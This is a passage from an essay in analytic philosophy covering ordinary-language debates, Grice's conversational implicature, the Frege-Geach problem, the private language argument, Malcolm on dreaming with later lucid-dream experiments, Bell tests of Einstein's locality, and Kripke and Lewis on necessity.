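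Mates pointed out that Ryle and Austin seemed to disagree about how people use the word "voluntary". Ryle had written that people ordinarily use "voluntary" and "involuntary" only for actions that ought not to be done, and that philosophers create the problem of free will by stretching these words to cover every action. But Austin had written that someone may join the army or make a gift voluntarily. Mates saw little hope of agreement in a larger sample if even two Oxford professors could not agree. He wanted philosophers to observe how people apply a word and to question them systematically about what they mean by it. He added that even if people used "voluntary" only for misdeeds, this might be because they talk more about things they disapprove of.

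People can be wrong about their own speech. The linguist William Labov met speakers in Philadelphia who said they never used "anymore" to mean "nowadays", but then used it that way.

Cavell (1958), in *Must We Mean What We Say?*, replied that native speakers do not generally need evidence for what people say in their language, because "they are the source of such evidence". A linguist describing English has to get his examples from them. Cavell used the clash between Ryle and Austin to show how philosophers can correct each other without a poll. Ryle had generalised too quickly, and Austin refuted him with the example of the gift, which Ryle could have thought of himself. Cavell proposed a better rule, that we ask whether an action was voluntary only when there is something fishy about it, though not necessarily something wrong. The question makes sense if a man leaves his house to his cat,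 but not if he gives someone an ordinary Christmas present.

In 1963 Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz objected that speaking a language is different from describing it. What native speakers say is evidence about English, but what they say about their own and others' speech may be false. For example, Cavell's rule is that asking whether an action was voluntary suggests something fishy about it. Hansen gives counterexamples adapted from a large collection of American texts. Someone might ask whether the contraception in a family-planning programme, or an administrative fee, was voluntary just to find out whether people had a choice, without suggesting anything fishy.

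Judgements of this kind are more reliable in some cases than others. Readers tend to agree with Austin about which donkey he shot by mistake and which by accident. Austin also told a story in which he is hurrying to stop a riot and drives over a child's go-cart because he will not take the time to move it. He said he did this deliberately but not intentionally. When Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla gave people the story without Austin's explanation, people showed no preference for either word. When the experimenters replaced his explanation with one that favoured the opposite answer, people's judgements reversed.

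Hansen thinks Cavell has a better reply to Mates. A mother who says "We send thank-you cards in this family" is setting a rule, so a count of unsent cards would not refute her. Similarly, a philosopher who says "We don't call that voluntary" may be proposing a rule for using the word. Any speaker of the language may make such a proposal, and it succeeds if others accept it. This answers the demand for evidence, but a metaphysician can decline the proposal, just as he could decline Carnap's.

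Cavell also argued that someone who asks whether you dress the way you do voluntarily must mean that there is something peculiar about your clothes. His critics could reply that this suggestion comes from the circumstances in which people use "voluntary", not from its meaning. Cavell considered this reply empty unless they could explain how meaning and circumstances are related and why the suggestion seems unavoidable, and Grice offered an explanation three years later.

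### Grice on "It looks red to me"

It would be very odd to look at a British pillar box in broad daylight and say "That looks red to me." People normally say this when someone doubts or denies that the thing is red, or might do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Austin had claimed that such sentences are only used correctly when there is some reason for doubt or denial. This claim threatened philosophers who hoped to use these sentences to define sense-data. If "It looks red to me" is neither true nor false when nobody has any doubt, it cannot be part of a general analysis of perception.

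Grice argued in *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961) that the remark about the pillar box is true, though boring and possibly misleading. He compared several cases in which a speaker implies something without stating it. For each, he asked whether the speaker could cancel the suggestion by adding "but I don't mean to imply that", and whether making the same claim in different words would have avoided it.

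| Remark | What it suggests | Can the speaker cancel the suggestion? | Would different words avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smith has left off beating his wife" | Smith used to beat her | No | No |
| "She was poor but she was honest" | Poverty contrasts with honesty | Yes, but it sounds eccentric | Yes, with "and" in place of "but" |
| "Jones has beautiful handwriting and his English is grammatical", as a tutor's whole report on a philosophy student | Jones is no good at philosophy | Yes | No |
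| "My wife is either in the kitchen or in the bedroom" | The speaker does not know which | Yes | No |

Suppose the husband in the last example knows that his wife is in the kitchen, and the house has only a kitchen and a bedroom. He can truly say that she is in the house. It follows that she is in the kitchen or the bedroom, so he can truly say that too. Grice explained why an "or" statement suggests ignorance by the general principle that one should not make a weaker statement instead of a stronger one without a good reason. Anyone who knows this principle can work out that a speaker who says "kitchen or bedroom" probably does not know which, so ignorance need not be part of the meaning of "or".

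Grice then imagined a man with "Smith's Disease", which sometimes makes red things look a quite different colour to him. During an attack, he stands with a friend in front of a pillar box that both know to be red, and says "That looks red to me." The friend, who knows nothing about the disease, finds the remark puzzling. When he learns about the attack, he will conclude that the remark was false. Such a remark can therefore be false when nobody doubts the colour, so doubt is not needed to make it true or false.

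An opponent could retreat to the claim that doubt is needed only for the remark to be true. Grice replied that he was prepared to say that nothing made it false that the palm of his hand looked pink to him, though he did not mean to imply that anyone might doubt that it was pink. This is wordy but intelligible, and it would be a contradiction if doubt were part of what he was stating. He also noticed that "This pillar box is red" would be just as baffling in the original situation, because both people can already see the colour. The oddity is therefore not specific to the word "looks".

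In lectures at Harvard in 1967, Grice developed these ideas into a general theory and introduced the term "conversational implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond what the words strictly mean. Hearers assume that a speaker is cooperating, for example by being truthful, relevant and sufficiently informative, and they work out what he must have in mind if that assumption is right. This answers Cavell's challenge, because asking whether you dress the way you do voluntarily is pointless unless there is some reason to wonder, and you naturally look for that reason in your clothes.

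Grice's theory also weakens any argument from "We would not say that" to "That is not true". Ryle thought it makes no sense to ask whether a boy was responsible for finishing his homework in good time. Perhaps he was responsible, and nobody asks because nobody doubts it. Malcolm's complaint that Moore had no occasion to say he knew he had a hand is open to the same reply. But Wittgenstein's reason for rejecting Moore's use of "know" does not depend on the remark sounding odd, so the theory does not weaken it.

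Hanfling objected that Grice himself constantly appeals to what we would say, yet reaches conclusions that admittedly contradict it. The friend's verdict on the man with Smith's Disease is one such appeal. If our reluctance to call a remark true counts for so little, it is fair to ask why our willingness to call one false should count for more. But Grice explains our reluctance by a principle that applies equally to many other remarks. A defender of Austin's conclusion would have to explain why a speaker can cancel the suggestion of doubt without contradicting himself.

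### Words inside an "if" clause

Some philosophers thought that certain words perform acts rather than describe anything. Austin pointed out that someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not reporting one. R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), explained "good" mainly by its use in commending things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested in 1949 that "He did it" often ascribes responsibility, much as a judge's verdict does. If calling an action voluntary is also a way of holding someone responsible, we need not look for a hidden mental event that makes it voluntary.

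The British logician Peter Geach attacked such theories in "Ascriptivism" (1960) and "Assertion" (1965). The following argument illustrates his objection:

1. If Smith's signature was voluntary, the contract is binding.
2. Smith's signature was voluntary.
3. Therefore, the contract is binding.

The argument about the contract has the form "If P, then Q; P; therefore Q", called *modus ponens*. Such an argument is valid only if P means the same in both premises. A lawyer who asserts the first premise is not holding Smith responsible for anything, and may then argue that somebody forced him to sign. If "voluntary" gets its meaning from the act of holding someone responsible, it cannot have that meaning in the first premise. The argument would then depend on an ambiguity, as does "If this is a bank, it lends money; this is a bank (of a river); therefore it lends money". But the argument about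 the contract is plainly valid.

Geach's best-known example is that if tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment it is bad. A person can accept this without condemning either action. Ayer had compared moral words to a tone of horror, but a tone of horror would be out of place in the "if" clause, so the comparison does not explain what "bad" contributes there. Geach credited the point to Frege, who had distinguished the thought a sentence expresses from the act of asserting it, and philosophers therefore call the difficulty the Frege-Geach problem.

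Hare replied in 1970 that the same is true of ordinary descriptions. Someone who says "If the cat is on the mat, it is asleep" doesn't assert that the cat is on the mat, yet we can still explain "The cat is on the mat" by saying what people use it to assert. Someone who accepts the "if" sentence is committed to the cat's being asleep once he asserts that it is on the mat. In the same way, Hare thought, someone who accepts the sentence about tormenting the cat is committed to condemning his brother's involvement once he condemns the tormenting.

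This shows that a word can keep its meaning where nobody performs the act, but it does not explain why it is inconsistent to accept the premises and reject the conclusion. With descriptions, this is inconsistent because the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, but a philosopher who thinks that moral judgements are neither true nor false cannot say this. Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that the "if" sentence expresses disapproval of people who condemn tormenting the cat but not getting someone else to do it. Critics answered that such people would have a moral fault, whereas someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion makes a logical mistake. Later solutions are more elaborate, but none has won general acceptance.

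Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is often its use can survive Geach's objection, as long as "use" includes what the word does in conditionals, questions and suppositions. The objection is more damaging to the attempt to dissolve the problem of free will. People may well hold someone responsible when they call his action voluntary, but they may also be describing the action.

### The private language argument

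In his private language argument, Wittgenstein rejects the idea that each of us learns what "pain" means from his own case, by attaching the word to a feeling nobody else can observe. If words cannot get their meaning this way, doubts about other people's feelings depend on an impossible account of how we learned to talk about our own.

Wittgenstein imagined someone who keeps a diary about a recurring sensation. The diarist concentrates on the sensation and writes "S" on the calendar, and does so again every day he has it. He cannot define "S" in words that other people understand, and the sensation has no natural expression, such as crying or holding his jaw. This makes his case different from a diary in a secret code, which somebody else could learn to read. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

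1. If "S" means a particular kind of sensation, the diarist could apply it wrongly, by writing it when he has a sensation of another kind.
2. There must therefore be a difference between a sensation's being S and its merely seeming to him to be S.
3. Nothing except how it seems to him could settle whether today's sensation is S.
4. Therefore, there is no such difference.
5. Therefore, "S" does not mean a particular kind of sensation.

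The diarist might say that he checks each sensation against his memory of the first. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. In 1954 Ayer replied that every check has to stop somewhere. When I look up a train in a timetable, I have to trust my eyes. Ayer saw no reason why the diarist should not likewise trust his ability to recognise S. A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that I may discover I misread the timetable when I miss the train, whereas nothing could ever reveal a mistake about S.

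Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, argued in "Private Languages" (1964) that this kind of answer relies on verificationism. She was discussing Malcolm's version, in which the diarist could not use "S" wrongly because nobody could find out whether he had. This follows if a sign has no meaning unless someone could find out whether it applies, but that is a form of the verification principle. Anyone who rejects the principle can say that today's sensation either is or is not of the same kind as the first, whether or not anybody can tell.

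Barry Stroud made a similar charge in 1968 against other arguments that start from what language requires, including one of Strawson's against scepticism. Stroud thought these arguments showed at most that we have to believe certain things in order to think and speak as we do. To show that those beliefs are true, the arguments would need the verification principle as an extra premise.

Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher, replied in 1971 that the private language argument is about whether the diarist ever gave "S" a meaning that he could remember, and does not depend on whether he can trust his memory. The diarist intended "S" to apply to every sensation of the same kind, but any two sensations are alike in some respects and different in others. An itch may resemble yesterday's in strength but not in place or duration. Wittgenstein had made a similar point about someone who points to a pencil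 and says "This is tove". The speaker might mean that it is a pencil, that it is round, that it is wooden or that there is one of it. Concentrating on a sensation, like pointing to a pencil, does not settle which respect is meant.

On this reading, the diarist has not laid down any rule that he could follow or break. So there is no hidden fact about whether he applies "S" correctly, and the argument doesn't need the verification principle to show this. This is the best reply to Thomson, but it also limits what the argument can prove. A person who already speaks English can use it to say which features of an itch matter, and then call itches of that kind "S". Only someone who had no such language and had to give his words meaning by attention alone would face the diarist's problem. Even then, an opponent could reply that some sensations are naturally so alike that attention to one picks out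 the whole kind.

The argument also leaves open whether a colour looks the same to different people, a question Schlick had called meaningless. Kenny's version explains only how words get their meaning, and two people could learn "red" by the same public standard even if their experiences differed. A critic would still need a premise like Schlick's to rule out a difference that nobody could detect.

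## Dismissed questions that experiments later reached

People can be wrong about whether a question could ever be tested. In the 1950s Malcolm held that it makes no sense to say that people have experiences during sleep, and the physicist Wolfgang Pauli thought it pointless to ask about unmeasured properties of particles. Experimenters have since produced evidence on both subjects.

### Malcolm on dreams

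Most people think of a dream as a series of experiences during sleep. Descartes relied on this view when he recalled dreaming that he was sitting by the fire and wondered whether his senses might be deceiving him again. Malcolm attacked the view in a 1956 article on Descartes and again in *Dreaming* (1959). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), his main target in the book was the laboratory study of dreams. Researchers had recently discovered that sleepers pass through periods of rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, in which their brain activity resembles that of waking people. In 1957 William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman proposed using REM sleep as an objective sign of when people dream and for how long.

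Malcolm held that our only criterion for whether someone has dreamed is what that person tells us on waking. He did not equate the dream with the report. But he saw no way to tell whether a report describes something that happened during the night or an impression that arose on waking, so he considered it senseless to ask which.

Malcolm also argued that, by the meaning of "asleep", anyone who is conscious in any way cannot be sound asleep. Someone who hears thunder and dreams of it, for example, is not sound asleep. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* describes a further argument about the sentence "I am asleep". Someone may mumble these words in his sleep, but if he is unaware of saying them he asserts nothing, and if he is aware of saying them he is awake and the sentence is false. Malcolm concluded that a sleeper logically cannot communicate with someone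 who is awake. He also thought that nobody can make a judgement he could not possibly communicate, so he held that sleepers cannot judge anything.

People say that they felt afraid in a dream. Malcolm replied that a man who felt afraid in a dream need not have felt afraid while asleep, just as a man who climbed a mountain in a dream did not climb one while asleep. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because being in bed all night rules out climbing a mountain but not feeling afraid.

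If Malcolm was right, Descartes did not need to worry about being deceived while dreaming, because a person who has no thoughts while asleep cannot be deceived while asleep. Malcolm also denied that Dement and Kleitman had discovered when dreams occur. He thought they had adopted a new criterion for dreaming, and so were using the old name for a new concept.

Putnam answered this last claim in 1962 with the example of multiple sclerosis. Doctors diagnose the disease from symptoms that vary between patients and resemble those of other diseases. Suppose they discover that a virus causes it and start testing for the virus. By Malcolm's reasoning, they would now be talking about a different disease. Putnam thought it obvious that they would have learned more about the same one. He also denied that English has any rule for Malcolm to appeal to. Someone compiling a dictionary would notice that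 a paediatrician has to be a doctor, but would find no such connection between dreams and waking impressions.

Putnam's example does not settle the matter alone, because some new tests do change what is being studied. But in the case of dreaming, the old criterion, people's reports on waking, supported the new one. Researchers connected REM sleep with dreaming because people woken from it usually reported dreams. In figures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites from a later review, people reported dreaming after about 82% of awakenings from REM sleep and 43% of awakenings from other sleep.

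Thomas Nagel objected in 1959 that even if Malcolm was right about the word "experience", he had shown nothing about whether anything goes on in our minds while we dream. In 1976 Daniel Dennett made this question more definite by suggesting that the brain might compose a dream without any experience and insert it into memory at the moment of waking, like a cassette ready for playing. The nineteenth-century scholar Alfred Maury had reported a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution by guillotine. He woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. The cassette theory explains how the dream's story could have led up to an event that nobody could foresee. It predicts the same waking reports as the ordinary view, but Dennett, unlike Malcolm, thought that other evidence could decide between them.

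### Signals from sleepers

Some of that evidence came from lucid dreams, in which people know that they are dreaming. REM sleep paralyses most muscles but spares those that move the eyes. Keith Hearne, in work reported in 1978, and Stephen LaBerge and colleagues, in a 1981 paper, used this to get messages from sleepers. The volunteers agreed beforehand to give a signal, such as looking from left to right three times, as soon as they realised that they were dreaming (PsyPost, 2024). They gave it while electrodes showed that they were in REM sleep.

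The signals answer a doubt Dennett had raised about lucid dreams. In a passage quoted in *Lucid Dreaming or Dreaming That You're Dreaming?*, he pointed out that a person who reports a lucid dream after waking may only have dreamed that she was aware of dreaming. A signal she gives during the dream, as she planned while awake, is evidence that she knew what she was doing. Researchers have also asked lucid dreamers to mark the start and end of a task with eye movements. Some tasks took slightly longer than they do in waking life, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dream arrives all at once on waking.

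All these volunteers knew in advance what they would have to signal. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, asked sleepers questions they had not heard before. Four laboratories, in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands, tested 36 people in 57 sessions. One participant was a 19-year-old American who had previously had only two lucid dreams. During a nap he signalled that he was dreaming, and an experimenter asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice. The experimenter repeated the question and got the same answer.

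Participants signalled a lucid dream in 26% of the sessions. The experimenters then asked them 158 questions. The experimenters also made 379 attempts with people in REM sleep who gave no sign of a lucid dream, either then or later.

| Response | After a lucidity signal (158 attempts) | No sign of lucidity (379 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Incorrect | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Ambiguous | 17.7% | 2.9% |
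| None | 60.1% | 96.6% |

Most questions got no answer, and the 29 correct answers came from only six people. But lucid dreamers' clear answers were right almost six times as often as they were wrong. The second column makes it unlikely that the experimenters mistook random movements for answers.

A small Swiss study had a similar result. Peters, Kummer and Erlacher (2024), in *Two-way communication in lucid dreaming*, applied one to four electrical pulses to the forearms of four lucid dreamers, who were supposed to count them and signal the number. Two dreamers responded, in five of the eleven trials. Four answers were correct, and in the other trial the dreamer started to answer before the pulses had ended.

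In *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*, Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023) asked 49 people, 27 of whom had the sleep disorder narcolepsy, to frown or smile during naps depending on whether they heard a real word or an invented one. Participants did not need to be dreaming lucidly. In non-lucid REM sleep, those with narcolepsy responded to 34% of the words and typically got about 73% of their responses right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Healthy participants responded to only 6.5%, compared with a rate of 2.2% for the same facial movements when no words were playing.

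Malcolm had already answered evidence of this kind by arguing that people who respond are not sound asleep. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* argues similarly, on physiological grounds, that signalling almost always goes with arousal from sleep and that lucid dreamers who signal are consciously beginning to wake up. But in the 2021 study, three independent experts agreed that the sleeper was in REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers. Türker and colleagues found that their participants' brain waves had the slow rhythms typical of sleep just before and after the words they responded to. They also found short bursts of faster activity in some regions, so parts of the brain may have been closer to waking than others.

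A follower of Malcolm could define sleep so that anyone who answers a question is awake. No experiment could then refute him, but he would no longer be discussing what Descartes, Dement and Kleitman wanted to know, which was whether people have experiences in the condition everyone had been calling sleep.

He might say instead that the concept of dreaming has changed since 1959, and that Malcolm was right about the concept as it was then. Researchers certainly rely less on waking reports now. In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues taught lucid dreamers to signal, with a code of sniffs and facial twitches, whether their eyes were open or closed in the dream and whether they could see anything. Eleven people gave 150 signals in REM sleep, and reported that closing their dream eyes made the scene fade only about half the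 time.

This probably does not amount to a new concept. In the 2021 study, some participants woke and remembered giving a different answer from the one the instruments had recorded. Anyone who understood the word "dream" in 1959 could understand the suggestion that these people had misremembered their dreams. That suggestion would have made no sense if the waking report had been the only criterion for what a person dreamed.

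The evidence is less direct for ordinary dreams. Hardly anyone can signal from one, and the healthy participants who frowned and smiled at words did not remember it, so a sleeper's correct response does not by itself prove that he experienced anything. Researchers have to argue from the resemblance of ordinary dreams to lucid ones, and from patients who lack the usual paralysis of REM sleep and act out what they later report having dreamed. Most philosophers now accept that dreams are experiences. Those who doubt it question the reliability of particular kinds of dream report rather than the meaning of "dream".

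### Pauli and Einstein's question

In letters to the physicist Max Born, Pauli criticized Einstein's belief that a particle has an objective state whether or not anyone measures it. Quantum mechanics predicts how often each possible result of a measurement will occur, and Pauli saw no need for anything more. On 3 March, in *Letter from Pauli to Born*, Pauli (1954) called Einstein's belief "a philosophical prejudice". *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010) quotes a comparison that Pauli borrowed from the physicist Otto Stern in a second letter, on 31 March. He wrote that asking whether something exists when nobody can know anything about it is like asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle. Pauli thought that Einstein's questions were always of this kind in the end.

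According to *Einstein's contributions to quantum theory*, Pauli understood Einstein's point much better than many others did. Einstein had published an argument with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen in 1935, and *Einstein's 1935 Letters to Schrödinger and Popper* (2025) traces its main premise through his letters of that year. Physicists usually explain the argument with a later example of David Bohm's. Two electrons interact, become "entangled", and then move far apart. When an experimenter measures an electron's spin along any chosen direction, it turns out to be either up or down. If experimenters measure both electrons along the same direction, they always get opposite results.

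Someone who measures the first electron can therefore predict the result for the second without going near it. Einstein assumed that nothing done to the first electron changes the real state of the second, a premise he called the separation principle. If so, the second electron must already have had some property that settled its result. Quantum mechanics assigns it no such property before the measurement, so Einstein concluded that the theory was incomplete.

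A theory that adds the missing properties is called a hidden-variable theory. Many physicists believed that no such theory could agree with quantum mechanics. Bohm printed a supposed proof of this in his textbook but soon, as *A Chorus of Bells* (2010) recounts, produced a theory of the kind he had ruled out. Pauli considered it "artificial metaphysics", according to *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*. The theory impressed a young Irish physicist, John Bell, who noticed that it allows a measurement on one particle to instantly affect the other. In 1964 he proved that any hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics must violate Einstein's separation principle in some similar way.

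### The bound of 2

Bell considered what happens when experimenters measure the two electrons along different directions. Experimenters usually test the CHSH inequality, a version of Bell's inequality from a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt.

Two distant laboratories each receive one electron from a pair. Each laboratory picks one of two directions at random, measures the spin along it, and records +1 or −1. Suppose that Einstein was right, so that the electrons carry their results with them. Let A₀ and A₁ be the results that the first electron would give for the two directions in its laboratory, and let B₀ and B₁ be the corresponding results for the second. By the separation principle, A₀ and A₁ do not depend on which direction the other laboratory picks. For each pair of electrons:

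A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁)

B₀ and B₁ are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, it is the other way round. The expression is therefore always +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs, which physicists call S, cannot be greater than 2.

Nobody can find all four results for a single pair, because each laboratory can measure along only one direction. But if the laboratories pick their directions independently of what the electrons carry, experimenters can estimate the average of each product from a different batch of pairs. For well-chosen directions, quantum mechanics predicts an average of about 0.71 for each of the first three products and −0.71 for the last. S is then 2√2, or about 2.83.

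The limit of 2 also holds if the electrons carry only probabilities, as long as the probabilities in one laboratory do not depend on what happens in the other. Bell complained that commentators nearly always said he assumed that hidden variables determine every result. As *The Evolution of the Bell Notion of Beable* (2023) documents, he insisted that he had started from locality, the idea that distant events do not affect each other, and had used Einstein's argument to derive determinism from it.

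For decades, experimenters found values above 2 but had to make extra assumptions. In some experiments, a signal could have passed between the two sides in time to affect the results. In others, the detectors missed many particles, and the ones they caught might not have been typical. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reported an experiment that avoided both problems. It used electrons in two diamonds, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart at Delft University of Technology. Each electron emitted a particle of light, and the two particles met at a third laboratory in between. A certain pattern of detections there showed that the electrons had become entangled, so the trial could count.

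Light needs 4.27 microseconds to travel between the two outer laboratories. Each laboratory set its measurement direction and finished measuring within that time, so no signal about one laboratory's setting could reach the other before it finished. Both recorded a result in every trial that counted, so undetected particles could not distort the average. The required pattern of detections was so rare that the team needed 220 hours to complete 245 trials.

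The Delft team found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. If locality and Einstein's objective states were both correct, the chance of a violation this large would be at most 3.9%, even if the equipment could adapt to the results of earlier trials. That is modest evidence on its own, but *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) describes two more experiments from 2015, in which other groups closed the same loopholes using light. The Delft team reported a second run in 2016, and *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020) also lists a later test with entangled atoms.

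These experiments exclude only a class of theories. Sen (2024) emphasises in *The 1964 paper of John Bell* that Bell ruled out hidden-variable theories that are local. Bohm's theory survives because it is not local. Any theory in which the choice of measurement directions is somehow linked to what the electrons carry also survives. No Bell test can refute the bare claim that particles have objective states when nobody measures them, and Pauli could still call that claim idle.

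But Einstein combined the claim with the separation principle, and together they imply that S cannot exceed 2, provided that the laboratories choose their measurements freely. This illustrates Quine's point that we test groups of claims against experience, rather than single claims. Bell regretted the outcome because he thought Einstein had been the more reasonable scientist. *A Chorus of Bells* quotes him as saying, "The reasonable thing just doesn't work." Since Einstein's answer turned out to be wrong, his question cannot have been empty.

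### Judging that no test is possible

Neither case is a counterexample to the verification principle. The positivists required only that a test be possible in principle, and by that standard Einstein's position was meaningful long before anyone knew how to test it. They did not have to agree with Malcolm either. Ayer argued in 1960 that behaviour and physiology could help to verify dream reports.

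These cases show how hard the verification principle is to apply. Schlick could say how one would observe the far side of the moon, because everyone knows what it is to travel somewhere and look. The algebra behind the CHSH inequality is simple, and physicists had known the relevant quantum formulas since the 1920s, but nobody had combined the two when Pauli wrote to Born. Pauli's failure to think of a test was weak evidence that there was none. To judge reliably that a claim is untestable, a critic has to consider every theory someone might combine it with, including theories nobody has thought of yet.

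Malcolm claimed to have a proof, but it relied on the meaning of "asleep" and so covered only people who were asleep in that sense. Experimenters could study people in REM sleep without finding a flaw in the proof, because their results did not depend on whether Malcolm would have called those people sound asleep.

In 1930 Pauli himself had proposed a particle that seemed likely to escape detection. He suggested that this neutral particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the energy that seemed to go missing in a type of radioactive decay. Physicists took the idea seriously because it preserved conservation of energy and because Enrico Fermi built a successful theory around it in 1934. Experimenters detected the particle in 1956, two years after Pauli's remark about angels.

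Dreams and entangled electrons don't show how often dismissed questions become testable, since they are good examples only because experiments reached them. In each case, as with the neutrino, somebody proposed a cause for something people had already observed, whether waking reports, matching measurements or missing energy, and a cause may have other effects that nobody has looked for. Schlick's nucleus inside the electron is different, because he stipulated that it has no effects at all. His question about whether colours look the same to different people is harder to place. We normally suppose that how a colour looks to someone helps to cause what he says about it, but Schlick imagined a difference that would never show up in anything anyone said or did.

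## Dismissed debates that philosophers took up again

No experiment has settled most of the questions that the two movements dismissed, but philosophers returned to many of them. Their return is weak evidence by itself that the questions are real, since fashions change. The evidence is stronger if somebody answered the old objections, or if new arguments made people give up their views.

### Necessity and essence

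The positivists traced necessary truths, such as that nine is greater than seven, to language. For Carnap, a sentence is necessarily true when its meaning guarantees its truth. If necessity is only this, it is confused to ask what a thing must be like regardless of how we describe it, for instance whether Socrates had to be human.

Quine was even more suspicious of necessity. Astronomers in his day counted nine planets, so "nine" and "the number of planets" referred to the same number. Yet nine seems to be necessarily greater than seven, while the number of planets does not, since there could have been only five. Quine concluded that necessity depends on how we describe a thing. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a mathematician who is also a cyclist. Perhaps mathematicians must be rational but need not have two legs, while cyclists must have two legs but need not be rational. Quine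 saw no sense in asking which of these traits the person himself must have.

In 1963 Kripke published a mathematical account of sentences about necessity. "Necessarily" means "in every possible world", and "possibly" means "in some possible world". The mathematics does not depend on any view of what possible worlds are, but it makes it easy to separate two readings of Quine's sentence about the planets:

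- In every possible world, the number of planets in that world is greater than seven. This is false.
- The number that actually numbers the planets is greater than seven in every possible world. This is true, because that number is nine.

Once we separate the readings, nothing suggests that describing the number nine differently changes its characteristics. According to Williamson, Quine first tried to prove that the logic of necessity was incoherent when applied to individual things. When it became clear that his formal arguments failed, he complained instead that the logic's sentences were unintelligible.

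Kripke answered Quine's complaint with an everyday example. Someone points to Richard Nixon, who won the American presidential election of 1968, and says that this man might have lost. Hardly anyone would object that this is true of him if we describe him as Nixon but false if we describe him as the winner. Quine's doubt departed from ordinary language, and Kripke's reply was one that an Oxford philosopher could have given.

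Kripke called an expression a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible world. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the winner of the 1968 election" is not, because it refers to Nixon in the actual world and to his opponent, Hubert Humphrey, in some others. Kripke combined this idea with a short proof that true identities are necessary. The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus had published a version of the proof in 1947.

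1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself: □(*x* = *x*).
2. If *x* and *y* are the same thing, whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*.
3. It is true of *x* that it is necessarily identical with *x*.
4. Therefore, if *x* and *y* are the same thing, they are necessarily the same thing: *x* = *y* → □(*x* = *y*).

Ancient observers called a bright body in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, and astronomers later discovered that both were Venus. Both names are rigid, so the proof shows that Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, although nobody could have found this out by thinking about what the names mean. The inventor of bifocals was also the first Postmaster General of the United States, but only because Benjamin Franklin happened to be both. These descriptions are not rigid, so the proof does not show that this fact is necessary.

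Kripke argued that when we try to imagine Hesperus and Phosphorus turning out to be two planets, we really imagine people who see one planet in the evening and another in the morning. These people have the same evidence as the ancients, but at least one of their planets is not Venus, so we have not imagined Venus being distinct from itself. Quine could still reject step 3, which assumes that a thing can have a necessary characteristic however it is described. The proof therefore works only for someone who already accepts Kripke's answer to Quine's doubts.

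"Hesperus is Phosphorus" passes Ayer's test of meaning, because astronomers tested it. But if it is also necessary, then necessity is not always a product of language, and philosophers who ask what has to be the case are not always asking about words. Ayer never accepted this. In the 1970s he read a paper against Kripke at his Oxford class every year, and Williamson recalls that the graduate students always tried and failed to explain what he had misunderstood.

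Kripke also thought that a particular wooden table could not have been made of ice. In 1982 the American philosopher Nathan Salmon showed that deriving this from Kripke's theory of names, as some readers supposed Kripke had done, requires a further premise about essences. Williamson concludes that the theory defeated arguments against essences but did not prove that essences exist. A sceptic can therefore accept everything Kripke said about Venus and still doubt that tables have essences.

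Strawson had returned to metaphysics in a more cautious way. In *Individuals* (1959) he set out to describe the framework of ordinary thought, which he believed has a core that never changes. The basic things in this framework are material bodies and persons, located in space and time. Strawson contrasted his "descriptive" metaphysics with the "revisionary" kind, which tries to replace our ordinary picture with a better one. A positivist could hardly object to a description of how people think, but such a description does not show whether the world is as people think it is.

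David Lewis, who had heard Strawson lecture at Oxford and then written his doctorate under Quine at Harvard, held that other possible worlds are as real and concrete as ours but have no spatial or temporal connection to it. There could have been talking donkeys, so on his view some world contains talking donkeys of flesh and blood. Lewis wanted to make necessity intelligible by Quine's standards. He could translate claims about necessity into claims about worlds and their inhabitants, using only the plain logic that Quine accepted, but Quine was not interested.

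Lewis also held that each person exists in only one world. He took "Humphrey might have won" to mean that in some other world a person very like Humphrey, his counterpart, wins. Kripke objected that Humphrey would not care about the victory of someone else, however similar. Lewis answered that it is still Humphrey who might have won, because this possibility consists in his having a counterpart who wins.

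In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis defended the existence of other possible worlds as part of the simplest and most powerful explanation of possibility and related subjects. Nobody could observe these worlds, and he did not claim that they affected what we observe here. Hempel had recommended comparing systems partly by simplicity and explanatory power, but he also asked how well the evidence supported them. Most metaphysicians, including Kripke, rejected Lewis's worlds and treated possible worlds as something more modest, such as ways things could have been.

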